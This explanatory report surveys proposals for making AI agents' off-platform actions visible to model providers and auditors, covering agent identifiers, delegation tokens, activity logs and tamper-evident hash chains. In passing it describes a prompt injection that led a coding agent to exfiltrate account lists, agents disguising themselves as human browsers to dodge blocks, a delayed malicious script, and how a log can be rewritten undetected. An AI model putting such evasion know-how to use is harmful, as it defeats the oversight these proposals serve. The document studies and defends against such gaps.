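# Proposals to make off-platform AI agent actions visible to providers or auditors

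## What a model provider sees when its customer runs the agent's tools

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, querying a database or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries them out. Often one company, the provider, runs the model and answers requests to it, while another, the integrator, builds the agent on that model and runs the software that carries out the actions. (The EU's AI Act defines "provider" differently, in a way that can include integrators.) The actions usually affect a system that belongs to someone else, such as a bank's system or a mail server, which is called the service here.

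When a customer runs the agent's tools, the agent's actions are off-platform. They happen on systems the provider does not run, and the provider learns about them only from the text the customer sends back. Researchers and companies have proposed ways to show more of these actions to the provider or to an auditor, a party outside both companies that checks what an agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the original three-part proposal: identifiers that mark an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and activity logs for later inspection. The proposal was meant mainly for agents whose inputs and outputs already pass through the company that serves the model.

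### One tool call, step by step

A model by itself only produces output. To turn it into an agent, the integrator wraps it in a harness, which every action passes through. Anthropic (2026), responding to a US government request for information on agent security, describes the harness as the software that manages prompts, formats tool calls, carries context from turn to turn and keeps the model working until the task is done.

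Take a constructed example, an agent that reads a firm's incoming invoices and pays them. One payment goes like this:

1. **Request.** The harness sends the provider the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may use. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments it takes. One of the tools makes bank payments.
2. **Proposed call.** The model replies with a tool call, a structured block that holds an ID, the tool's name and the arguments: this supplier, 4,800 euros, this invoice number. Then it stops and waits.
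3. **Execution.** The harness reads the block and runs the firm's own payment code, which sends an order to the bank.
4. **Effect.** The bank moves the money, or fails to.
5. **Tool result.** The harness writes a short text about the outcome and labels it with the ID of the call it answers.
6. **Next request.** The harness sends the conversation again with the call and the result added at the end. The model goes on from there, with another call or a final answer.

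The provider takes part in steps 1, 2 and 5. Steps 3 and 4 happen elsewhere, and the result from step 5 reaches the provider inside the next request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own" and receives the schema and the result, but not the code behind the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same loop into five steps and lets the developer choose the format of the result, which may be structured data, an error code or plain prose. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* makes the content of a result optional, so a result containing only the ID of the call is valid.

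Some tools run on the provider's machines, including web search, web page fetching and code execution on Anthropic's platform. The integrator switches the tool on, and the provider's servers run the operation and feed the output to the model, sometimes several times before sending a reply. The provider therefore has a first-hand record of what ran and what came back, so one proposal is for providers to run more tools. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that integrators define and run themselves.

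Tools for shell commands, file editing, and desktop or browser control form a mixed category, because Anthropic publishes the schema but the integrator's software runs them. A provider that finds one of its own tool names in its records can't tell from that name where the command ran, or whether it ran at all.

### How the proposal and the effect come apart

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a compact way to state the problem. They describe a tool call by four things: the action *a*, the response *r* that comes back, and the states of the world before and after, *S* and *S′*. A tool is atomic if

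*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

that is, if the response faithfully encodes the change that took place. Agent frameworks usually assume this. Real systems often violate it, because the channel through which an action takes effect is separate from the channel that carries the reply. In these terms the provider holds *a* and *r*. It never holds *S* or *S′*, and it can infer the change from *r* only where the tool is atomic and the integrator passes the response on unaltered.

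The simplest way the provider's view can differ from what happened is that a call the model requested never runs. In the developer documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic explains how the surrounding software can approve, change or refuse each call before it executes. After a refusal, the model gets a message with the reason. An integrator's own harness doesn't have to report that a call didn't run. In a test environment, it may answer every payment call with an invented success so that developers can try the agent without spending money, and to the provider these calls look like real payments.

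The harness can also change a call's arguments before running it, for instance to clean up a file path, and HexDocs' *User Input*, an unofficial port of Anthropic's documentation, adds that the model then sees the result without being told of the change. If the invoice firm caps single payments at 4,000 euros, its harness could lower the amount and still return "paid". Some arguments never reach the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values their code already has, and gives the example of a refund tool with no parameters, where the code supplies the order number. This is sensible because the model can't mistype the number, but it leaves the provider with a record that the model asked for a refund and possibly nothing about which order.

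The result a tool returns can also mislead the provider. A batch job may apply only half its changes and still return the standard HTTP success code, a case that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues class as partial success. A check made too soon after an update may read old data and show no change. The integrator can also withhold detail on purpose, say by returning only "done" to keep customer data off the provider's servers, and the provider cannot tell such a result from one that is simply short.

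Effects can also occur without a proposal from the model. OpenAI recommends merging functions that always run one after the other, so a single call may set off a second action that the model never requested. A nightly script can use the same bank credentials as the agent. A clerk can manually finish a payment that the agent left incomplete, and the bank may be unable to tell the clerk's order from the agent's.

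The provider may also be unable to tell which requests belong to the same session, meaning the full set of model requests that make up one run of one agent. Requests arrive separately, and one customer's account can include requests from many agents. The integrator may also spread the work over several companies' models. Chan and colleagues point out that a user could build an agent by combining systems from different suppliers, none of them significant enough alone to justify oversight. In the invoice agent's case, a request that updates a supplier's bank details and a later one that pays that supplier each look routine. Someone who could see that both belong to one session, perhaps through a session identifier, might well stop the payment.

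### One invoice, two payments

A call can also run more than once, and the proposals will have to deal with this version of the invoice example. The agent proposes one payment of 4,800 euros. The harness sends the order and the bank executes it, but the confirmation does not arrive in time. The firm's code treats the missing confirmation as a failure and sends the order again. The bank executes the second order too, so the supplier receives 9,600 euros in total. This time the confirmation arrives, and the harness returns "paid" to the model.

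| Party | What its records show |
| --- | --- |
| Provider | One proposed payment of 4,800 euros and one result, "paid" |
| Integrator | Two orders, one timeout and one confirmation, if the harness logs its retries |
| Bank | Two executed payments of 4,800 euros |

An action can be duplicated without anyone lying or any component behaving unusually. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this kind of failure in a sandbox of six simulated services. Li injected faults such as lost replies and compared the agents' behaviour with a ledger of what had taken effect, over 25,930 runs. One condition added a layer that silently resends a request up to three times after a timeout or server error, as common client software does by default. With four models pooled, the share of faulted runs in which every required action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The resending layer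 created the duplicates before the model saw anything, so the provider would not have seen them either.

When a request times out, the integrator knows little more than the provider. The timeout looks the same whether the order never arrived, the bank executed it but the reply was lost, or the order is still in a queue and will go through in a minute. Checking before resending helps in the first two cases but fails in the third. Li proves that no strategy based on checking alone can rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Even the strongest models in the study, which almost never duplicated an action after a lost reply, did so in 56% of runs where the first request was still on its way. In another kind of fault, the network delivers a single request twice. The harness's log then contains one order, one confirmation and no error, and only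 the service's own records contain the second execution.

A well-known fix is the idempotency key, a unique label that the sender puts on the order and reuses on every retry, so the bank can recognise the second copy and ignore it. When Li made keys available for every operation that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The invoice can therefore go wrong as described only if the bank's interface takes no key, the harness sends none, or the harness creates a new one for the retry.

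The agent's closing message is little help in finding such errors. In the part of the study with no hidden retry layer, 1,279 runs ended with at least one duplicated effect, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. Li injected the faults deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often real payments go out twice.

### What Anthropic could learn from 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the model. The researchers could not reconstruct how each customer had built its agent, so they analyzed each tool call individually, together with the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions) and the conversation up to that point.

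Claude, Anthropic's own model, read each tool call and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. It also judged whether a human seemed to be involved and whether the action could be undone. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Privacy constraints kept them from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they validated the classifications against internal data where they could.

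Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The human-involvement figures are upper bounds, because validation showed that Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

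The 0.8%, roughly 8,000 calls in the sample, is a share of calls, not of agents or tasks. Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls in a row. If a coding agent edits files 199 times and then emails a customer, only one of its 200 calls (0.5%) is irreversible, even though the task ended with an irreversible action.

The word "appeared" also matters, because the classifier worked from the proposed call and its context. One of the high-autonomy clusters consisted of cryptocurrency trades for profit, and Anthropic states that it has "no way to determine" whether the trades Claude orders are executed. It also believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. The count therefore includes actions that never happened. It also misses retries and any further action that the integrator's code attached to a call, so the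 invoice agent's 9,600 euros would count as one payment call.

The same study shows that what a provider can see depends heavily on who runs the harness. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could link its requests and follow entire sessions. They measured how often users interrupted the agent and how long it worked before stopping. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within about three months. Anthropic reports no reliable way to group separate requests to its public API into sessions, and it calls for cross-industry research on ways to do this while preserving privacy. It also warns that an agent that looks autonomous from the API may have a human reviewer further downstream. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, and the company expected riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common.

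### Hashes, signatures and the truth of a record

The facts about the invoice that the provider can't see are in the bank's ledger and perhaps in the harness's log. An outsider who wants to use those records has to rely on whoever keeps them, and many of the proposals use two cryptographic tools to make that safer.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produce the same string, and changing one digit produces a completely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a string. If the integrator gives an auditor the hash of Monday's log on Monday evening, the auditor can ask for the log on Friday, compute the hash again and detect any edit made in between. The auditor needs the hash early because an integrator that holds the only copy can edit the log and replace the hash with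 a new one.

A digital signature ties data to a signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software uses the private key to compute a string, the signature, from the message, and anyone can check it against the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the private key signed exactly that message. That person may have stolen the key, though, and the message may still be false.

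Suppose the invoice firm signs every entry in its log and sends the hashes to an auditor each evening. Integrity means that the entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, but the auditor can confirm this only from each evening's handover onwards. Before then, the firm holds both the log and the signing key, so it could alter an entry and sign it again undetected. Completeness, a separate property, means that the log contains every relevant action. If the harness records only final outcomes, it will write a single entry, "4,800 euros paid", and leave out the attempt that timed out. The signatures and hashes will still be valid, so the auditor will count one payment and see no sign of the other attempt.

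A log can be complete and unaltered but still inaccurate. If the bank paid twice, an entry that reads "paid once" was false when the harness wrote it, whether someone meant to deceive or the software had no record of the first payment. If the network delivered the order twice, the log could contain every order the harness sent and every reply it received, unaltered, and still show only one payment. The auditor would find the second only by comparing the log with the bank's statement.

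## Identifiers that link an outside action to an agent

To compare an agent's log with a bank statement, an auditor first has to work out which transactions the agent made. If the invoice firm pays forty suppliers a day, some through its agent and some through a clerk, dates and amounts may not be enough to tell the two apart. An agent identifier is a label that marks an action as an agent's and, in stronger forms, shows which agent acted and for whom.

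### What the label covers and who can read it

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes agent identifiers and leaves three choices to the designer. The first is which outputs carry an identifier. For an image, the identifier would be a watermark, which a hostile user may easily remove. For a request to a service, it can be a header, which is metadata sent with the request. Identifying purchases is probably more important than identifying lookups, and some actions matter only above a threshold, such as a request for a large amount of computing power. The second choice is who can read the identifier. For a payment, this could be the bank, the payee, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or several of them. The third is whether the identifier shows only that some agent was involved or singles out a particular one.

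The invoice firm could use one label for everything it automates, one for the invoice agent as a product, or a new one each time the agent runs. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for the narrowest kind. They attach an ID to an instance, defined by one user and one history of interaction, which is roughly a single chat session. The ID combines a system identifier, which every copy of the system shares, with a unique instance identifier. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Existing labels are too coarse to separate them. For example, an API token, the secret string that a customer's software uses to log in to a service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only at that one service.

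Instance IDs can also link to each other. In a hypothetical case from the ID paper, a user's agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents, perhaps running on several providers' models. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls, and each ID links to the ID of the agent that created it. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user by tracing IP addresses, only more slowly. The user could also prevent two instances from being linked by copying text from one into the other by hand.

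A provider can create an ID for an off-platform action, but the integrator's harness contacts the bank, so the bank receives the ID only if the harness passes it on. The ID paper notes the same problem for people who use a customer's product, because the provider would have to work with the customer to get the ID to them.

A label alone is of little use to someone who doesn't know the agent, so Chan and colleagues add an agent card, a set of facts that the label carries or links to. The card covers the underlying system, including test results and past incidents, and the particular agent, including its tools, permissions and goals and whether a person or another agent launched it. It can also list the people and companies involved. If a regulator hears of financial scams and finds an identifier on the transactions, it can use the card to find the provider and ask it to investigate the agent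 or shut it down. A card for the invoice agent might give a limit of 5,000 euros per payment, and a bank that received an order for 50,000 would have a reason to hold it.

Even a card that provably comes from its stated author may contain mistakes or be out of date. For example, when the ID paper came out in 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation.

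The card also doesn't have to make anyone's name public. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) separate the agent's ID from identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking them to the agent. They compare this with licence plates and vehicle registries. A bank could store the ID, but only an authorised party, such as a court, could find out whose agent it was.

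### Web Bot Auth, from key to check

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their IP address and their User-Agent string, a self-description sent with each request. But anyone can copy a User-Agent string, and several companies may share responsibility for the IP address of a rented cloud machine. Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, adds a digital signature to the request. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major of Google.

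Suppose the invoice firm adopts it and the bank checks signatures. The process then runs as follows:

1. The firm creates a key pair and gives the private key to the software that sends the agent's requests.
2. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own website.
3. For each request, the software signs certain parts and adds three headers. They hold the signature, the address of the directory, and a list of what the signature covers, together with its creation time, its expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
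4. The bank, or a proxy in front of it, fetches the directory or uses a saved copy, and picks out the key that matches the fingerprint.
5. It checks the signature and the expiry time. What it does next, whether it accepts, slows or blocks the request, is its own policy.

The bank can't rely on the address in the header until step 4, because a sender can type any address. The bank must also look up the address and the key as a pair. If it looked up the key alone, a stranger could sign with a key the bank already had on file, put a respected company's address in the header, and have the request attributed to that company.

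A valid signature proves that someone who holds a private key matching a public key at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Because the fixed path on a website is reserved for its operator, the bank can also conclude that whoever runs the invoice firm's domain vouches for the key. The bank would usually be right to conclude that the firm sent the request, but this assumes that nobody has stolen or borrowed the key and that the request isn't a copy of an earlier one. Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

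The bank also can't tell from the signature which run of the agent sent the order. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), is about clients that identify themselves as belonging to a company or developer, or as part of a product. The bank doesn't learn whom the agent acted for either, because the draft leaves out user login and delegation. The software signs the order before the bank acts on it, so the signature can't contain information about the effect.

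The draft also leaves a gap for payments. A request's body normally contains the amount and account number, but the draft doesn't require the signature to cover the body. The signature must cover only the address of the key directory and either the site's name or the full address of the page. If it covers just the site's name, anyone who gets the headers, say from a proxy's log, can attach them to a different order to the same bank until the signature expires. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. An agent can close the gap by adding a hash of the body and signing that too. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory hash would force agents to hold back data they would otherwise stream. An optional hash is reasonable for a search crawler, but a bank would want one on every order.

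The IETF group had planned to submit its authentication standard for approval in April 2026. The Meunier and Major text became a working group document only on 1 September, and it is still a draft.

### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, only one of 30 prominent agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests in this way. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public documentation on the 30, which included chat assistants, browser agents and business workflow tools, and asked the developers for corrections. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used User-Agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so that their traffic resembled a person's. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that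 they were dealing with an AI.

These figures cover only what developers documented, because the researchers didn't test how the agents behaved. An agent may identify itself even if its developer hasn't documented this, and software may not always use the string its developer publishes. Perplexity publishes User-Agent strings, but Cloudflare reported undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic strings to get around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent.

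The Index is also limited to ready-made, general-purpose products. It would exclude an agent that a firm builds to handle its own invoices, so the figures don't measure how often such agents identify themselves. Makers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent.

The Index counts agents but not the websites that check them. The draft standard contains some signs of use. Meunier and Major list a demonstration server run by Cloudflare and explain how to handle an older header format that some deployments still send. Their draft lets a website check signatures itself or leave this to a proxy, which can store keys once for many sites.

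### Session identifiers for the provider

A session identifier would help the provider group an agent's requests into sessions, which is otherwise difficult, whereas Web Bot Auth labels requests to websites. The harness would generate a random string when a run begins and send it with every request to the model until the run ends. The provider could then connect, for example, a change to a supplier's bank details with the payment that follows it.

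The integrator has to supply the identifier, because a provider can issue one when someone clicks "new chat" in its own app but can't tell where one run stops and another starts through an API. If a run used two providers' models and the harness sent both providers the same identifier, an investigator with access to both providers' records could reconstruct the run.

A session identifier is only the integrator's claim that certain requests belong together. An integrator might carelessly use one string for a thousand runs, or dishonestly use a new string for each request to hide a long run. The provider can partly check the claim, because two requests with different strings but the same long conversation history probably belong to one session. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for finding related instances, but consider it invasive enough that it may suit only high-stakes uses.

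### Tokens that name the person behind the agent

Suppose the firm's finance manager switches on the invoice agent and it makes a payment. The manager requested the work, the model chose the action, the harness holds the bank credentials, and the bank received the order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes many security problems to this division of roles. Its review of 89 sources found that few documented deployments can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it later.

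A delegation token records part of that chain. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose building it from OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. The manager logs in to an authorization server, a system that grants access on the bank's behalf, and approves the agent's request. The agent proves its own identity to the same server and receives a token. It presents this token to the bank with each order, so the manager never gives the agent a password.

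The token's client_id field identifies the agent, and its sub field identifies the manager. Other fields specify which service should accept the token and which actions it permits. The bank can therefore record that the invoice agent sent the order and that it acted for the manager. The bank can't conclude that the manager wanted this particular payment, because a token usually works for many transactions. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that after the bank receives an order, its systems swap the token for a short-lived transaction token, which has a unique ID and is tied to one transaction and its amount.

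Their draft also gives each agent a single stable identifier, written like a web address, that names a piece of running software within an organisation. The agent must prove that it controls the identifier, using credentials that expire quickly. The model must never see those credentials, since an attacker could plant text that tricks it into revealing them. The agent identifies itself the same way to the model's provider and to outside services, so both could log the same identifier. The draft calls the fixed API keys in common use an antipattern. With those keys, the provider can link a request only to whoever holds the key.

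By September 2026, the IETF working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

### Matching one proposal to two payments

Kasselman and colleagues say every audit record should include the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the action, the time and a correlation identifier. A correlation identifier is a string that different parties store with their records of the same transaction. An investigator can use it to match the provider's records with, for example, a bank's.

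In the invoice case, the agent proposed one payment of 4,800 euros and the bank executed two. Suppose the harness had created the session identifier 7f3a and sent it to the provider. Suppose it had also attached that identifier and the ID of the tool call, number 19, to each order it sent to the bank. Web Bot Auth allows an agent to add headers like these and include them in the signature. An investigator who searched both logs for 7f3a would find three entries:

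| Log | Time | Session | Tool call | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | 10:02:05 | 7f3a | 19 | Model proposes a payment of 4,800 euros |
| Bank | 10:02:07 | 7f3a | 19 | Payment of 4,800 euros executed |
| Bank | 10:02:41 | 7f3a | 19 | Payment of 4,800 euros executed |

Both payments trace to the same tool call, so the duplication happened after the model made that call. If the model had made two calls, the provider's log would contain a second one with its own number, and one of the payments would carry that number. If the bank keeps the signatures, they can help narrow down the cause. A harness that signs each attempt separately produces two signatures with different creation times. If both orders arrived with the same signature, either the network delivered one order twice or some software resent an exact copy.

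The investigator would learn less from a coarser identifier. A signature that leads only to the invoice firm's domain would show that the firm's software sent both orders. Those orders would look normal on a day when the firm owed the same supplier 4,800 euros for each of two invoices.

No finished standard defines how to pass a tool call's ID from the provider through the harness to the bank, but the idea is under discussion. The agenda for a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's workload identity group included a "Cross-Principal Transaction ID" and several other proposals on delegation. The investigator would also need access to both the provider's and the bank's logs. The provider has no right to the bank's records, and the bank normally doesn't know which provider's model was involved.

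Matching the two logs is reliable only if the harness works correctly, because the harness attaches the identifiers at both ends. A faulty harness could put one session's identifier on another session's order, and the logs would then match but attribute the order to the wrong session. It could also leave the identifiers off, in which case the bank's entry would still record that money moved, but nothing would connect it to the agent.

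### Stolen keys, shared names and disguised agents

A thief who copies the invoice firm's private key can sign orders that pass every check in Web Bot Auth. The firm's only remedy is to delete the public key from its directory, but a bank that saved a copy will keep accepting orders signed with the stolen key until that copy expires. The sample directory in the draft lets copies last a day, and Meunier and Major define no way to warn websites sooner. Until then, the thief's orders appear to come from the firm. The ID paper warns that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. It recommends against treating an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation.

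An identifier is less useful when several parties share it. If a company sells an invoice agent to 500 firms and signs all their requests with one key, a bank receiving those requests can't tell the firms apart by signature. If one firm misbehaves, the bank has to block all 500 or none. Meunier and Major advise against using one key for unrelated agents, but giving each product its own key still doesn't distinguish between customers of the same product. People can also lend an ID on purpose. Chan and colleagues expect the risk to the lender's reputation to discourage this, though they see no good way to stop someone from using their ID to buy goods and then giving the goods to someone else.

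An agent can avoid the system by imitating a person. If it drives an ordinary browser from a home connection, it sends the same kind of request as its owner, and checking signatures won't reveal it. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and they warn websites not to infer anything from a missing signature, because most web requests have none. An investigator therefore can't assume that people made a bank's unlabelled payments unless the bank can detect unlabelled agents and refuses them.

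The labels that help an investigator can also help someone build a profile of a user. If an assistant shows the same instance ID to a pharmacy, a travel site and a newspaper, the three can compare records and learn a lot about its user, much as advertisers do with cookies. The ID paper adds that a government could force a provider to reveal which account an ID belongs to, or an attacker could steal the list that matches IDs to accounts. Meunier and Major recommend changing keys and avoiding keys tied to one person. However, changing keys does little to prevent tracking if the directory's address stays the same, because websites recognise the address. An address shared by thousands of users hides each of them, but it leaves the bank with the problem of the 500 firms.

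A harness could avoid some of this by giving every service a different random label for the same session and sending the provider the full set. The bank and the pharmacy could not match their records, but an investigator with the provider's log could still connect each action to its proposal. However, services would lose a way to warn each other. In another of the ID paper's examples, an agent malfunctions and spams several websites at once, and the provider notices because all of them report the same ID. With separate labels, the provider would have to look up the reported labels before it could see that a single agent was responsible.

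## Activity logs kept by the company running the agent

Identifiers help an investigator match two records of one payment, but only if someone has kept those records. The integrator is well placed to do so because its software handles every tool call. It can keep an activity log, which records the agent's inputs, tool calls and results. The integrator also chooses at what point to record actions, which can affect whether the log contains one payment or two.

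### The same invoice in five logs

Suppose the invoice firm has moved its payment code out of the harness and into a tool server, a separate program that carries out tool calls for one or more agents. The retry that caused the double payment now happens inside the tool server, which returns only "paid" to the harness. The harness log lists one payment and the tool server's log lists two, though each log is accurate about its own program.

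The company could also log the agent's activity from the operating system, the network, or a model gateway, which is a proxy that forwards all the company's requests to the model.

| Where the firm logs | What the log contains | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model gateway | One proposed payment and one result, "paid" | Everything between the proposal and the result |
| Harness | One call to the tool server and one result, "paid" | Retries inside the tool server |
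| Tool server | Two orders, one timeout and one confirmation | The conversation that led to the payment, and actions through other tools |
| Operating system of the tool server | A program that contacted the bank twice | The content of the messages, unless the recorder reads them before encryption |
| Network | Encrypted traffic to the bank at two times | The amount, the payee and the task behind the payment |

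None of these logs includes the bank's side, so an order that the network delivered twice would still need the bank's own records.

The harness log is usually the only one that exists. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and in all sixteen only the harness wrote the record. They also found that these records can have gaps even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

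A harness log has little detail about what an agent does through shell commands, because one logged command can start many programs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records from the operating system instead. It captures the text exchanged with the model before encryption and after decryption, along with the files opened, programs started and connections made. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a step in building the software. AgentSight captured the whole sequence. Running AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

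AgentSight follows the programs an agent starts and looks for events shortly after a model's reply, so it can miss delayed effects. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The agent exits, and an hour later the system's scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker. A harness log contains the scheduling but not the connection. AgentLoupe labels every file the agent writes with the model interaction behind it, and a program that opens the file inherits the label. It traced both delayed attacks that Bao and colleagues tried and slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8%. They haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or get lost.

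Both tools run on machines that the integrator administers, so the integrator can switch them off.

### What an entry needs

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose an entry with eight fields. For the second order in the invoice case, they might look like this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Intent | Model proposed paying this supplier 4,800 euros for this invoice |
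| Policy evaluation | Below the 5,000-euro limit, so allowed |
| Human approval | None required |
| Execution | Order sent to the bank at 10:02:41, with the exact amount and account |
| Effects | Confirmation from the bank |
| Context provenance | Hash of the invoice the agent read; live system, not a test |
| Code provenance | Versions of the harness and the payment tool |
| Delegation provenance | No other agent requested the payment |

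Because intent and execution are recorded separately, a reader of the log can see when a harness changed the amount before sending the order. The effects field, however, contains only the integrator's account of the bank's reply. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers' contracts may forbid recording it.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, the researchers looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry.

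The minimum list in the identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues is shorter. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list includes the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording "payment requested" without the amount. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. Without amounts, for example, an auditor can't check a rule that payments above 5,000 euros need approval.

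Logs should also record each retry separately. According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct steps, so a log may show that an email was sent but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version.

The closest thing to a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for fields such as the agent's ID and version, the conversation ID, the model and errors. (A span is a record of one timed operation, such as a model request.) Before the project moved the conventions to a new repository in June 2026, they required only two fields in every record of an agent run: the type of operation and the model's provider. Message text was optional and carried a warning that it probably contains personal data. Two logs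 could therefore both follow the conventions but differ greatly in what an auditor could learn from them.

According to Greptime (2026), the conventions have also covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tool servers, since version 1.39. A harness and a tool server can therefore describe the same call in compatible terms. The software company TinyFish objects that the agent fields identify which software ran but not who authorised it to act. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August and still marked the conventions as in development. Products already use them, however, and the monitoring service Honeycomb notes that Claude Code fills in many of the fields itself.

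*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a rival proposal designed for audits from the start. It requires log entries to record the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome, and it links the entries in a hash chain. Sharif submitted it to the IETF as an individual, and the IETF hasn't adopted it.

### A hash chain with three entries

A log on the firm's own disk is a file that the firm can edit. A hash chain makes edits harder to hide by storing in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain for the invoice, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

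| Entry | Hash of the previous entry | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0000 | Model proposes a payment of 4,800 euros |
| 2 | a3f1 | First order sent to the bank, no reply |
| 3 | 7c20 | Second order sent to the bank, payment confirmed |

The hash of entry 3 is e95b. This last hash is the head of the chain.

Suppose an employee wants to hide the first order and changes entry 2 to "bank unreachable, no order sent". The new entry 2 has the hash 1d84, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c20. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

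The employee can repair this by writing 1d84 into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3 from e95b to b607, but no other entry contains the hash of entry 3, so the chain is consistent again. If a thousand entries followed, a short program could recompute them all. Signing the entries wouldn't help, since the firm holds the key. A reader who receives only the finished file can't tell that it was altered.

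A checkpoint held by someone else prevents this. Suppose that just after the payment the firm sent an auditor the number of entries, 3, and the head, e95b. When the auditor later recomputes the head and gets b607, the mismatch shows that the log was rewritten. The checkpoint reveals nothing about the payment. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package whose author, Brian Kuan, plans to fund it by offering this kind of outside witness as a service.

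The count and the head also protect the end of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and a hash chain alone exposed the changes at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no other entry contained that entry's hash. The simulated attackers did not recompute the later hashes, and if they had, the chain alone would have exposed none of the changes.

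The firm can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last checkpoint.

### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one old entry against the head of a hash chain, an auditor needs all the entries after it too. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. If the hashes of the three invoice entries are *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the Flight Recorder repeats the last one to complete the pair:

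*left* = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*right* = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₃)

*root* = H(*left* ‖ *right*)

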